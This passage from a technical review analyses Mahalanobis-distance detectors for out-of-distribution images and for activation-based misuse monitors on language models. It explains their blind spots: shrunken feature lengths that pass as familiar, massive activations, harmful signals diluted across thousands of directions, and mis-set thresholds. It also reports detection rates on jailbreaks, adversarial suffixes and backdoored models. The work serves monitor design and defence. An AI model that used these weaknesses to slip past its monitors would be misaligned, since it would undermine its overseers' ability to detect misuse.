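Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with the real ones. The real lengths had heavy tails and varied widely, both between classes and within them, while the artificial lengths hardly varied. Quantile plots also suggested heavy tails. These compare the sorted values along one direction with the values a Gaussian would give, so Gaussian data fall on a straight line. For SwinV2-B and another model, DeiT3, the ends of the plot bent away from the line in all three directions tested. The ViT's plot was nearly straight, and the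 model's feature lengths varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts.

In SwinV2-B, length also correlated strongly with the score. Longer vectors got larger distances whether or not the image was familiar, so the detector accepted unfamiliar images with short vectors. To test whether length was the cause, Müller and Hein rescaled the vectors of unfamiliar images and changed nothing else. When they doubled the lengths, the detector caught every unfamiliar image. When they halved the lengths or shrank the vectors to zero, it missed all of them, so it accepted even a vector of zeros, which carries no information about any image, as familiar.

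The same weakness explains some failures on synthetic images, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce short vectors. SwinV2-B missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 tests on synthetic images.

The remedy was to divide every vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new image. This gave the following miss rates at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over five test sets:

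| Model | Raw features | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B with steady lengths | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Scaling features to unit length helped 41 of the 44 models, and afterwards SwinV2-B failed none of the 17 synthetic tests. The average gain was 7.6 points, but it falls to about 6.6 without the contrastively trained ResNet50, which improved by 51 points. Two of the three models that got worse were ViTs from the same training recipe, whose feature lengths already varied little. That fits the heavy-tail explanation well, but unit length also made the class covariances more alike, so tails may not account for the whole gain.

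Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found a smaller benefit in a follow-up on 12 vision models, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. Scaling features to unit length lowered the average miss rate from 37.2% to 36.0%. They then divided each vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives unit length. Choosing β separately for each model, using only familiar images, lowered the average to 35.3%. The best β varied a lot and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length, so length is evidently a useful signal in some models and a nuisance in others.

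### Evidence from language models

Müller and Hein compared the same Gaussian detector on raw and unit-length features. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for language-model activations, so the existing evidence is indirect.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much the length of the last prompt token's vector varies in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Lengths were fairly steady in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more in most layers of Gemma. They suspect that the position of Gemma's normalisation steps causes the greater variation.

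They also trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on unit-length vectors did about as well as probes on raw vectors, while probes given only the length performed close to chance. Dividing by length should therefore remove variation while losing little information about these concepts. This result may not carry over to misuse monitoring, because a probe learns one direction from labels, while a one-class monitor adds up thousands of directions without labels. Also, none of the four datasets was a collection of jailbreaks.

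Another reason to expect length to matter less in language models is that most current transformers rescale the residual stream before each block processes it, so the outputs of later blocks depend mostly on the vector's direction. A builder can read the activation just after this step. In models that rescale without first subtracting an average, this gives the same D² as scaling the activation to unit length. The step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, but fixed non-zero weights do not change D² once the Gaussian is refitted.

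Detectors already differ in whether they normalise their inputs. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which models only safe text, normalises its text embeddings to remove differences in scale between encoders. Chen, Kur and colleagues do not include a unit-length version of their one-class Gaussian in their main comparison. The Gaussian's recall at a 5% false-positive rate was higher on Gemma 4 26B than on their five other models. This is a bit surprising given the vector lengths that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, but they tested Gemma 2, and the newer model may well behave differently.

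Differences in scale can even reverse a monitor's ranking. In Saghir (2026), *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, a distance score tended to rank hateful tweets as more ordinary than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same inputs. Both used nine features summarising how the activations of Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer, far fewer than a monitor's 4096 coordinates.

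This happened because the hateful tweets clustered tightly. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus a term for the spread around that centre. The hateful tweets had the more distant centre, but their spread was so much smaller that most of them still ended up closer in. When Saghir stretched the group around its own centre to match the benign spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545. Equalising the spread in the same way lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam was more spread out than ordinary messages, which had helped the score detect it. A builder with only benign examples can't tell which case applies.

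### How massive activations enter the fit

Massive activations, the few coordinates with values thousands of times larger than the rest, cause a different kind of heavy tail. It is confined to a few coordinates instead of being shared by all of them. Suppose a coordinate has a massive value M in a share p of benign prompts and is close to zero in the others. Its mean is pM and its variance is p(1 − p)M². A prompt with the massive value therefore adds

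(M − pM)² / (p(1 − p)M²) = (1 − p)/p

to its squared distance. M cancels, so only the frequency matters. If one benign prompt in a thousand has the massive value, that prompt gains 999, which is enough to take it from 4096 past the Gaussian threshold. If one in ten has it, the gain is 9 and nobody would notice. If every prompt has the same massive value, it goes into the mean and does no harm at all.

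Heavy tails also make the monitor less sensitive, because rare extreme values inflate the standard deviation. If one prompt in a thousand has the value of 17,664 that Chen, Tian and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, a harmful shift of 10 units in that coordinate adds 0.0003 to the squared distance, compared with 100 if the standard deviation were 1.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined middle-layer activations from ten models in the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families over five million tokens of Wikipedia text. A single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, which they attribute to massive activations. A plain distance from the mean would measure little besides variation along that direction. D² divides by the variance in each direction, so this one contributes 1 on average, like any other, and the monitor becomes almost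 insensitive to differences along it. Losing one direction out of 4096 matters little unless the harmful inputs happen to differ there.

### What each remedy discards

The available remedies fix different problems, and each throws away some information:

| Remedy | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Excluding start tokens | Everything at the first token position |
| Clipping | How far a coordinate goes beyond a set limit |
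| Unit length | The length of the whole activation |
| Tyler's estimator | The size of each benign example's deviation, during fitting |
| Minimum covariance determinant | The most outlying benign examples, during fitting |

**Excluding start tokens** loses almost no information for a monitor that averages over tokens, because in the model that Shi and colleagues examined, the first token's vector hardly depends on the text. Whether this is enough depends on the model. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A builder therefore has to repeat this measurement after dropping the token.

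**Clipping** caps each coordinate at a limit, for example five standard deviations from its median, with the standard deviation estimated from the middle half of the data so that extreme values don't inflate it. It works at any token position. Clipped coordinates still appear extreme, but the difference between values such as 50 and 17,664 is lost because both are set to the limit.

Clipping activations in a monitor doesn't affect the model, because the monitor clips its own copy and the model carries on with the originals. Changing the originals can reduce the model's accuracy. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero cut its accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones made almost no difference. The paper also cites an earlier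 finding that replacing massive activations with their average across inputs hardly affects performance. If so, their exact values contain little information about any particular prompt, and a monitor loses little by capping them.

Clipping does not correct for a scale factor that all coordinates share. In the t example, capping coordinates at five standard deviations would change fewer than one coordinate per ten vectors, and recall would stay at about 3%.

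**Scaling activations to unit length** removes a shared scale only if that scale multiplies the whole activation, including its mean. In the t example, the scale multiplies deviations from the mean. If the mean is far from the origin compared with those deviations, all vectors already have nearly the same length, so dividing by it leaves the varying scale in place. If the mean is at the origin, as in the calculation above, the AUROC drops to 0.5, because all directions there have equal variance and every unit vector, benign or harmful, gets exactly the same D². Müller and Hein's gains show that neither case describes their vision models, but a builder has to check whether either describes a given language model.

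Scaling to unit length also works badly on vectors with massive activations. If the ordinary coordinates have a combined length of about 300, a single additional value of 17,664 makes the scaling shrink them to under 2% of their usual size, and the monitor loses most of the information it could have used. Dropping or clipping the massive coordinates before scaling is better.

**Robust scatter estimates** replace the ordinary covariance with one that outliers affect less, which helps when a few bad examples have distorted the fit. They don't change the formula for the score. In the t example the covariance was already exactly right, so no robust estimate could improve the 3% recall.

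Tyler's estimator, which the statistician David Tyler introduced in 1987, solves

Σ̂ = (d/n) Σᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ / (yᵢᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the deviation of benign example i from the centre and the sum runs over all n examples. Σ̂ is on both sides, so the computation starts from a guess and repeats until the matrix stops changing. Dividing by each example's own squared distance gives all examples equal weight, however extreme they are. The equation fixes the shape of Σ̂ but not its overall size, so the threshold has to come from observed scores. It also needs more examples than coordinates.

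Equal weighting protects well against outliers that point in many different directions, but massive activations tend to point the same way every time. Tyler's estimator breaks down when more than one example in d lies along a single line, which is a very low limit at d = 4096. With the earlier massive value of 17,664 and a standard deviation of 1 in the other coordinates, Tyler's estimate of the massive coordinate's standard deviation is about 1.3 if one prompt in 10,000 has the massive value, compared with 177 from the ordinary covariance. If one in 1,000 has it, Tyler's estimate is about 490, hardly better than the ordinary estimate of 560.

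The minimum covariance determinant, which Peter Rousseeuw developed in the 1980s, handles both cases. It selects the h of n examples whose covariance has the smallest determinant, meaning that they fill the smallest ellipsoid. It computes the mean and covariance from those examples, then enlarges the covariance to make up for the trimming. With h at about half of n, it can withstand corruption of nearly half the data. Trying every subset is usually impractical, so algorithms start from small random subsets and repeatedly keep the h examples closest to the current fit.

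At d = 4096, this method needs a lot of data. If the subset size h is no larger than d, the determinant is zero for every subset, so the search cannot choose between them. Using half the examples therefore requires more than 8,192 examples in total, and many more for a good estimate. The examples the method leaves out may also be legitimate, such as prompts in a less common language, and the monitor will then treat similar prompts as suspicious.

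None of the studies above tests either estimator on language-model activations. Both would also need clipping at the scoring stage, because once the fit ignores the massive values, a benign prompt that has one gets a squared distance of about 300 million. Fixing only the fit would therefore remove the blind spot but guarantee a false alarm on these prompts, which are one in a thousand.

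## What happens when variance is spread unevenly across directions?

A Gaussian can have any covariance, so it can model variance that is uneven across directions. But the unevenness affects which harmful inputs a one-class monitor can detect. The monitor divides by the variance in each direction, so a small shift in a direction where benign activations hardly vary can raise the monitor's score more than a large shift in a direction where they vary a lot.

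### The distance as a sum over directions

The principal directions of the covariance are its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. In these terms, the squared distance is

D²(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀ(x − μ))² / λᵢ

Each term in D² averages 1 for benign inputs, whatever its eigenvalue. If benign activations are Gaussian, D² therefore follows the same chi-square distribution whether the eigenvalues are all equal or the largest is a million times the smallest. Anisotropy (very unequal variance across directions) does not affect the false-positive rate if the builder knows the covariance exactly.

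If harmful activations are benign ones shifted by a fixed vector δ, the shift adds Σᵢ (vᵢᵀδ)²/λᵢ to D² on average. Because each term is divided by the variance λᵢ, a shift of a given length adds more along a low-variance direction. This is why Q scored higher than P in the two-coordinate example, although both were equally far from the mean.

The builder has to estimate the eigenvalues, and small samples distort the smallest ones most. If an estimate is a tenth of the true value, that direction contributes 10 to the average benign score instead of 1. The score therefore depends heavily on the directions whose variance is estimated least accurately.

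### How uneven real activations are

Researchers summarise a spectrum (the sorted list of eigenvalues) by counting how many directions matter, and they count in several ways. The participation ratio is

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The first measure equals d when all d directions have equal variance and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The effective rank is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance. The effective rank has the same range but gives more weight to the many small eigenvalues. A third measure is the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the variance.

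These counts can differ widely. Suppose d = 4096 and the jth largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j. The participation ratio is then 48, the effective rank is about 430, and about 1,680 directions are needed to reach 90% of the variance. A report that activations "occupy about 50 dimensions" may therefore be correct but of little use to someone building a monitor, because D² gives all 4096 directions equal weight.

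Power laws describe parts of real spectra. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters and fitted power laws to the covariance of their hidden states. Models trained with different batch sizes had different spectra even when they predicted text equally well, so a model's spectrum can't be inferred from how well it predicts text. The fits covered ranks 100 to 800 at most, which leaves out the directions with the least variance.

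*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured participation ratios in the residual stream on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At the final layer, the ratios were 113, 23 and 31 in the Pythia and Qwen models tested. Variance at that layer was much more concentrated in the GPT-2 models, while in the Qwen models it was concentrated at the middle layer. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 directions held 40% to 90% of the variance in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. That figure probably overstates the concentration at any one layer, because the analysis pooled vectors from all layers, so differences between layers also count as variance.

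The layer matters a great deal. Delisle and Tan, who traced dominant directions to massive activations, also followed the largest direction through Pythia-160M:

| Where the activation is read | Share of variance in the largest direction |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layer 4 | 93% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 | 64% |
| After the final normalisation | 6% |

In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout, so training produces the dominant direction. A share of 93% caps the participation ratio at about 1.15, no matter how the remaining variance is split among the other directions. In layers like this one, the participation ratio mostly measures the massive activation.

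Other work measures activations inside the feed-forward (MLP) blocks. These vectors are usually wider than the residual stream and have just passed through a nonlinear function, so their spectra can't substitute for those of the activations a monitor reads. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of these blocks. In the largest model, widening them from 768 to 6,144 coordinates raised the effective rank from 221 to 1,777 but the participation ratio only from 20 to 80, because most of the added directions had little variance. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found that the effective rank of feed-forward activations, as a fraction of their width, was lower in larger models.

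Most of these measurements, like the tests of Gaussian shape, used tokens from ordinary text instead of one vector per prompt. Someone building a monitor can compute the relevant eigenvalues from the benign reference set in a few lines of code, though the smallest ones will be unreliable.

### A harmful signal lost among thousands of directions

Even if benign activations are exactly Gaussian with a known covariance, a one-class monitor can miss a clear difference between harmful and benign inputs. Suppose harmful activations are shifted by 3 standard deviations along one direction, and the builder doesn't know which. The shift adds 9 to the average squared distance. At d = 4096, the benign squared distance has a standard deviation of about 90, so an increase of 9 is barely detectable.

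For a shift of r standard deviations, the AUROC is approximately

Φ( r² / √(4d + 4r²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With r = 3 and d = 4096, the AUROC is 0.53, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 1.3%. A monitor that flagged inputs at random would catch 1%.

Detection becomes easy if the builder knows the direction of the shift. The monitor can then score each input by its position along that direction, where benign inputs have mean 0, harmful inputs have mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. AUROC rises to 0.98 and recall to 75%. The one-class monitor, which doesn't use the direction, would need a shift of about 17 standard deviations to reach the same recall.

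The cost depends on how many uninformative directions the monitor adds up:

| What the monitor measures | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance over 4096 directions | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| Squared distance over 100 directions, including the right one | 0.67 | 5% |
| Squared distance over 10 directions, including the right one | 0.86 | 26% |
| Squared distance along the right direction | 0.97 | 66% |
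| Position along the right direction, with the sign known | 0.98 | 75% |

Anisotropy does not affect the results in this table, because a shift of 3 standard deviations adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance whether the direction has high or low variance. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) proves more generally that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the one-class AUROC depends on the shift only through its length after whitening.

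A harmful class is easier to detect when it differs from benign inputs in many directions. Shifts of 3 standard deviations in each of 25 directions add 225 to D², which raises recall to about 55%. The one-class monitor is therefore best suited to inputs that are unusual in many ways, such as text in an unfamiliar format. A plainly worded harmful request may differ from benign ones in only a few directions.

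In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) provide some evidence that dilution matters in real models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted their detectors only on examples of the correct behaviour. The squared distance between the two groups' means, divided by the total variance, predicted how well detection worked. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

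Those limits are close to what the dilution formula predicts. If the shift lies along a direction of average variance, a ratio of 0.01 adds 0.01 × 4096, or 41, to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. A ratio of 0.1 adds 410, which gives an AUROC of nearly 1. The match may be partly luck, since real shifts don't lie along directions of exactly average variance and the covariance estimates contained errors.

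### When dividing by variance helps

Instead of D², a builder could use the ordinary squared distance from the mean, which doesn't divide by anything. The ordinary distance gives a loud direction more weight in the score, which also means more of its noise. Its benign standard deviation is √(2 Σᵢ λᵢ²), compared with √(2d) for D². For a small shift along direction k, comparing the added distance with the benign standard deviation shows that whitening helps when

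λ_k < √( Σᵢ λᵢ² / d )

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square eigenvalue. In the 1/j power law with d = 4096, it roughly equals the 50th-largest eigenvalue. Whitening therefore hurts for signals in roughly the 50 highest-variance directions and helps for signals in the rest.

With this spectrum, a shift of 3 standard deviations along the highest-variance direction gives an AUROC of about 0.95 with the ordinary distance and 0.53 with D². A shift one-sixth as long, along the direction ranked 1,000th, reverses the result, with D² reaching 0.97 and the ordinary distance about 0.55. Choosing between the two distances therefore means guessing which directions harmful inputs will differ along, and a builder without harmful examples has little to base that guess on.

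#### Evidence for signals in quiet directions

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that misbehaviour shows up where normal processing varies little. At the last prompt token, their monitor subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's. It divides each coordinate of these differences by its standard deviation, estimated from 200 clean examples, and computes one Mahalanobis distance per layer. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the layer scores, of which there are only 28 to 48.

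On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with a threshold designed to flag 10% of clean inputs, the monitor caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks based on the "DAN" role-play template. It caught 65.5% to 99% of prompts with adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimised to defeat the model's refusals. In separate tests on models with planted backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), the monitor flagged an average of 12.5% to 15.7% of clean inputs per model, which would be too many for most chat services.

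On some models, the monitor was worse at detecting harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreak. It flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama, at least, it seems to respond more to the unusual wording of a jailbreak than to the harmful goal.

These results support scaling coordinates by their variance, but they don't test full whitening, because Min and colleagues treat each coordinate separately and ignore correlations within a layer. As the two-coordinate example showed, a principal direction can have low variance even when no single coordinate does, and scaling the coordinates separately doesn't make that direction stand out.

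#### Evidence for signals in loud directions

Balachandran studied detectors whose signal was mostly in high-variance directions. The detectors recorded how a fine-tuned classifier's representation changed when parts of its attention were switched off, and summarised each input in 77 numbers. In four settings covering text, images and documents, the tenth of directions with the highest variance held 86% to 94% of the squared shift between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The tenth with the lowest variance held less than 0.5% of that shift but accounted for 9% to 27% of the separation in squared Mahalanobis distance.

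To measure the effect on detection, Balachandran moved the covariance step by step towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the ordinary one:

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, full whitening | AUROC, ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.868 | 0.908 |
| Newsgroup posts, noise added instead of switching off attention | 0.830 | 0.907 |
| House-number images | 0.980 | 0.996 |
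| Advertisements among documents | 0.934 | 0.953 |
| Forms among documents | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Sentence pairs from an inference test | 0.838 | 0.808 |

Ordinary distance outperformed whitened distance in four of the six settings. The paper attributes this to whitening emphasizing noise, and proves that whitening always moves a larger share of the separation into directions with little benign variance. But the proof doesn't show that this is harmful. If the builder knows the eigenvalues exactly, separation in those directions is genuine, because the shift there is large compared with the benign spread. Whitening does harm because it gives the noise in every direction equal weight, and because errors in small eigenvalues add more noise. It is hard to infer from 77-number summaries how much whitening would hurt a misuse monitor with thousands of coordinates.

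#### Whitening with labels

The trade-off largely disappears once labelled examples determine the direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the plain difference between class means with versions adjusted for the covariance, as in LDA. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in the residual streams of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best adjusted directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference reached 0.60 to 0.89.

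A monitor trained on labelled examples uses only one direction, so dilution is not a problem, and whitening turns that direction away from high-variance activity unrelated to the label. The best results came from equally weighting the estimated covariance and a covariance with the same variance in every direction. Full whitening was impossible because there were fewer examples than coordinates.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

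Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed a way to cancel the uninformative directions without identifying them. Their method needs familiar data sorted into classes. It fits a Gaussian to each class k, with a covariance that all classes share, and a single background Gaussian to all the data with the class labels ignored. The score is

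min over k of [ D²_k(x) − D²_background(x) ]

In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so subtracting the distance to one from the distance to the other removes that direction and keeps the directions that distinguish the classes.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and +1 on the first coordinate, unfamiliar inputs had means of −3 and +3, and the standard deviation was 0.25 in every dimension. The unfamiliar means were 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean on the first coordinate, but the plain distance reached an AUROC of only 83%, which is what the dilution formula gives for r = 8 and d = 1024. The relative distance reached 100%.

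On the first coordinate, the background has variance 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625 because it includes the gap between the classes. An unfamiliar input at 3 has a class distance of 2²/0.0625 = 64 and a background distance of 3²/1.0625, about 8.5. Subtracting the background distance from the class distance gives a score of 55.5. A familiar input at 1 scores −0.9. The other 1,023 coordinates contribute almost nothing to either score because the class and background Gaussians match on them.

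On real data, the gains were largest for networks that had not been fine-tuned on the familiar classes. With the pre-trained language model BERT, using the relative distance instead of the plain distance raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported requests to a dialogue system from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, the plain distance did slightly better, at 97.9% against 97.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features, so the subtraction helps little.

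A one-class misuse monitor can't use this method directly. If the class and background Gaussians are both fitted to the whole benign reference set, they are identical and every input scores zero. The builder has to sort benign prompts into classes, for example by topic, or collect a broader background dataset. Sorting by topic would preserve the directions that separate topics, but harmful requests may not differ from benign ones in those directions.

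The limited results from language models are discouraging. Johnston and colleagues tried the simplified relative distance that Anthropic used for harmful requests in preliminary experiments, and it did poorly compared with the plain distance. They report that Mallen and colleagues found the same in 2024. The plain distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The simplified version has no separate Gaussian for each class, so we can infer little from these results about Ren and colleagues' original method, which remains largely untested for misuse monitoring.

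### Keeping only the loudest directions

A simpler way to reduce dilution is to drop most of the directions. The builder projects activations onto the m directions with the largest variance and adds up only the terms of D² for those directions. This also avoids dividing by the smallest, worst-estimated eigenvalues.

Ren and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, using pictures from CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar inputs. The two groups differed in their average distance along the 120 highest-variance directions, but hardly at all along the rest. The AUROC was 75.0% with all directions and peaked at 79.7% with the 76 highest-variance ones, slightly below the 81.1% of the relative distance. Removing the highest-variance directions instead made detection worse. But Ren and colleagues chose 76 by trying every value on the test data, which someone building a misuse monitor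 without harmful examples can't do.

If harmful inputs differ from benign ones only in the directions that projection discards, no threshold on the score can separate them. This is a serious risk in the residual stream, because the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones the model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that intervening on the eight highest-variance directions affected the model about one-fifth as much as intervening on random ones. All six models it tested needed 70% to 90% of their width for later computation.

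Massive activations make variance an even worse guide to which directions to keep. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a single direction covers at least 90% of the variance, so a monitor that kept only enough directions to reach 90% would measure little except the massive activation. Clipping the massive coordinates first avoids this.

The builder can put the discarded directions in a second score with its own threshold. If each threshold flags 0.5% of benign inputs, the combined false-positive rate is at most 1%. Because the first score then covers far fewer directions, it dilutes a signal in those directions less. The second score can still respond to a large shift in the discarded directions, but a small shift there remains as hard to detect as before.

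## Do benign and harmful activations share a covariance?

Benign and harmful activations probably don't share exactly the same covariance, but nobody appears to have measured the difference at full dimension on the prompts a misuse monitor processes. Builders assume a shared covariance mainly because separate ones take a lot of resources to estimate and store. The harm from a wrong assumption depends on how the builder sets the threshold and how far apart the class means are.

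### Why builders assume it

At d = 4096, giving the harmful class its own covariance adds 8.4 million entries to estimate from the harmful examples alone. With 200 harmful examples, the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least 3,897 of the 4,096 directions. It has no inverse, so the monitor can't compute a squared distance from the harmful class.

Pooling gets around this. The builder subtracts each example's own class mean and estimates one matrix from all the deviations together, which amounts to

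Σ̂ = (n₀Σ̂₀ + n₁Σ̂₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

where the subscript 0 marks the benign class and 1 the harmful class. With 10,000 benign and 200 harmful examples, 98% of the weight is on the benign matrix. A "shared" covariance is then really the benign covariance applied to both classes.

Sharing a covariance also saves memory, which is why Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) use one for both safe and harmful prompts in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. The resulting linear rule only has to store a few vectors per layer, which they put at about 24 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 8B. Two full inverse covariances at the same precision would take 67 megabytes per layer, or about 2.1 gigabytes over 32 layers.

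### What a linear rule gives up

The best possible ranking of inputs is by likelihood ratio: how much more probable the harmful distribution makes an activation than the benign one does. No other score has higher recall at any false-positive rate. For two Gaussians, its logarithm is

½(D₀² − D₁²) + ½ ln(|Σ₀| / |Σ₁|)

where |Σ| is the determinant. When the covariances are equal, this reduces to the LDA score, so LDA ranks inputs as well as any method could. When they differ, the best score is quadratic and LDA loses that guarantee.

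LDA does keep a weaker one. For any linear score with weights w, the AUROC is

Φ( wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w) )

and the weights that maximise it are (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This is LDA with the two covariances weighted equally. So LDA still has the best AUROC of any linear score, provided the builder doesn't weight the classes by their number of examples. A pool that is 98% benign has no such guarantee.

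In high dimensions, a quadratic rule can in principle far outperform a linear one. Suppose harmful activations have the same mean as benign ones but 5% more variance in every direction. Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but at d = 4096 the squared distance has an AUROC of 0.94, because thousands of small differences add up. If harmful activations have 5% less variance instead, the squared distance ranks them backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.05, much as it did with Saghir's hateful tweets. The quadratic rule works in both cases because it accounts for which class is more spread out. But these figures assume that the builder knows both covariances exactly, and real estimates can easily be off by more than 5%.

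### Equal means, unequal recall

Unequal spread also affects a monitor that uses a single direction. Let benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful scores have mean 2 and standard deviation s. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs. Recall is then 1 − Φ((2.33 − 2)/s):

| Harmful standard deviation | Recall at 1% false positives | AUROC | Recall with the best quadratic rule |
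|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.96 | 27% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 46% | 0.74 | 50% |

The harmful mean is below the threshold, so the monitor catches only the upper part of the harmful distribution, and a narrower distribution has less of its mass there. AUROC ranks the three cases in the opposite order, so a builder who compared them by AUROC would expect the best detection where recall is worst. With a harmful mean of 3, which is above the threshold, recall is instead highest for the narrowest distribution, at 91%, compared with 75% for the middle one and 59% for the widest.

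In one dimension the quadratic rule adds at most four points here, so wrongly assuming a shared covariance does little harm to ranking. It can do much more harm to the threshold. Suppose the builder has equal numbers of both classes and computes the 1% threshold from the pooled variance. With a harmful standard deviation of 3, the pooled variance is 5 and the threshold rises to 5.2. Almost no benign input reaches that, and recall drops from 46% to 14%. With a harmful standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.84 and the monitor flags 3.3% of benign inputs instead of 1%. Setting the threshold from observed benign scores avoids both errors.

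### Why the standard test fails

The textbook test for equal covariances is Box's M, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1949. *Visualizing Tests for Equality of Covariance Matrices* (2018) gives the statistic, which for two classes is

M = (n₀ + n₁ − 2) ln|S| − (n₀ − 1) ln|S₀| − (n₁ − 1) ln|S₁|

Here S₀ and S₁ are the estimated covariances and S is the pooled estimate. If the true covariances are equal, M should approximately follow a chi-square distribution with d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. A much larger M suggests that the true covariances differ.

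The test needs more examples than coordinates in each class. *Homogeneity Test of Several High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices for Stationary Processes under Non-normality* (2020) points out that otherwise the determinant of a sample covariance matrix is zero and its logarithm is infinite. At d = 4096, most collections of harmful prompts are too small for the test.

Having more examples than coordinates doesn't make the test reliable either. *Corrections to LRT on Large Dimensional Covariance Matrix by RMT* (2009) explains that when dimension and sample size are both large, the likelihood-ratio statistic for equal covariances drifts to infinity even when the covariances are equal. A monitor might compare two classes with identical Gaussian covariances, 10,000 examples each and d = 4096. The chi-square approximation predicts a value of about 8.39 million, with a standard deviation of about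 4,100, but the actual value would be about 10.7 million. Box's small-sample correction brings that down to about 8.48 million, which is still more than 20 standard deviations too high, so the test would reject equality every time.

Heavy tails cause false rejections even with a single coordinate, where the test compares two variances. Excess kurtosis κ inflates the test statistic by a factor of about 1 + κ/2. With Laplacian data, for which κ is 3, a test designed to reject equal variances 5% of the time rejects them more than 20% of the time. Since activations are not jointly Gaussian, a rejection could result from heavy tails rather than different covariances.

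Statisticians have developed alternative tests for high-dimensional data. *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) proposes one test that compares whole covariance matrices and another that compares the covariances between two blocks of coordinates. The 2020 paper instead replaces each determinant with the sum of all the matrix's entries, which is easy to compute at any dimension. But that sum is the variance of the total of all coordinates, so the test compares variance along only one direction, and a massive activation could dominate the result.

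The builder needs to know whether a difference in covariance changes the error rates. With enough prompts, even a valid test will detect any real difference as statistically significant, including one too small to change those rates.

### Müller and Hein's deviation score

Müller and Hein measured the size of the difference instead. For each image class k they compared the class covariance Σₖ with the shared covariance Σ, after whitening with the shared one:

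A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σₖ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

In a direction u of length 1, the class has 1 + uᵀAu times the variance that the shared covariance predicts. The deviation score is the average of (uᵀAu)² over random directions:

score = (2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2))

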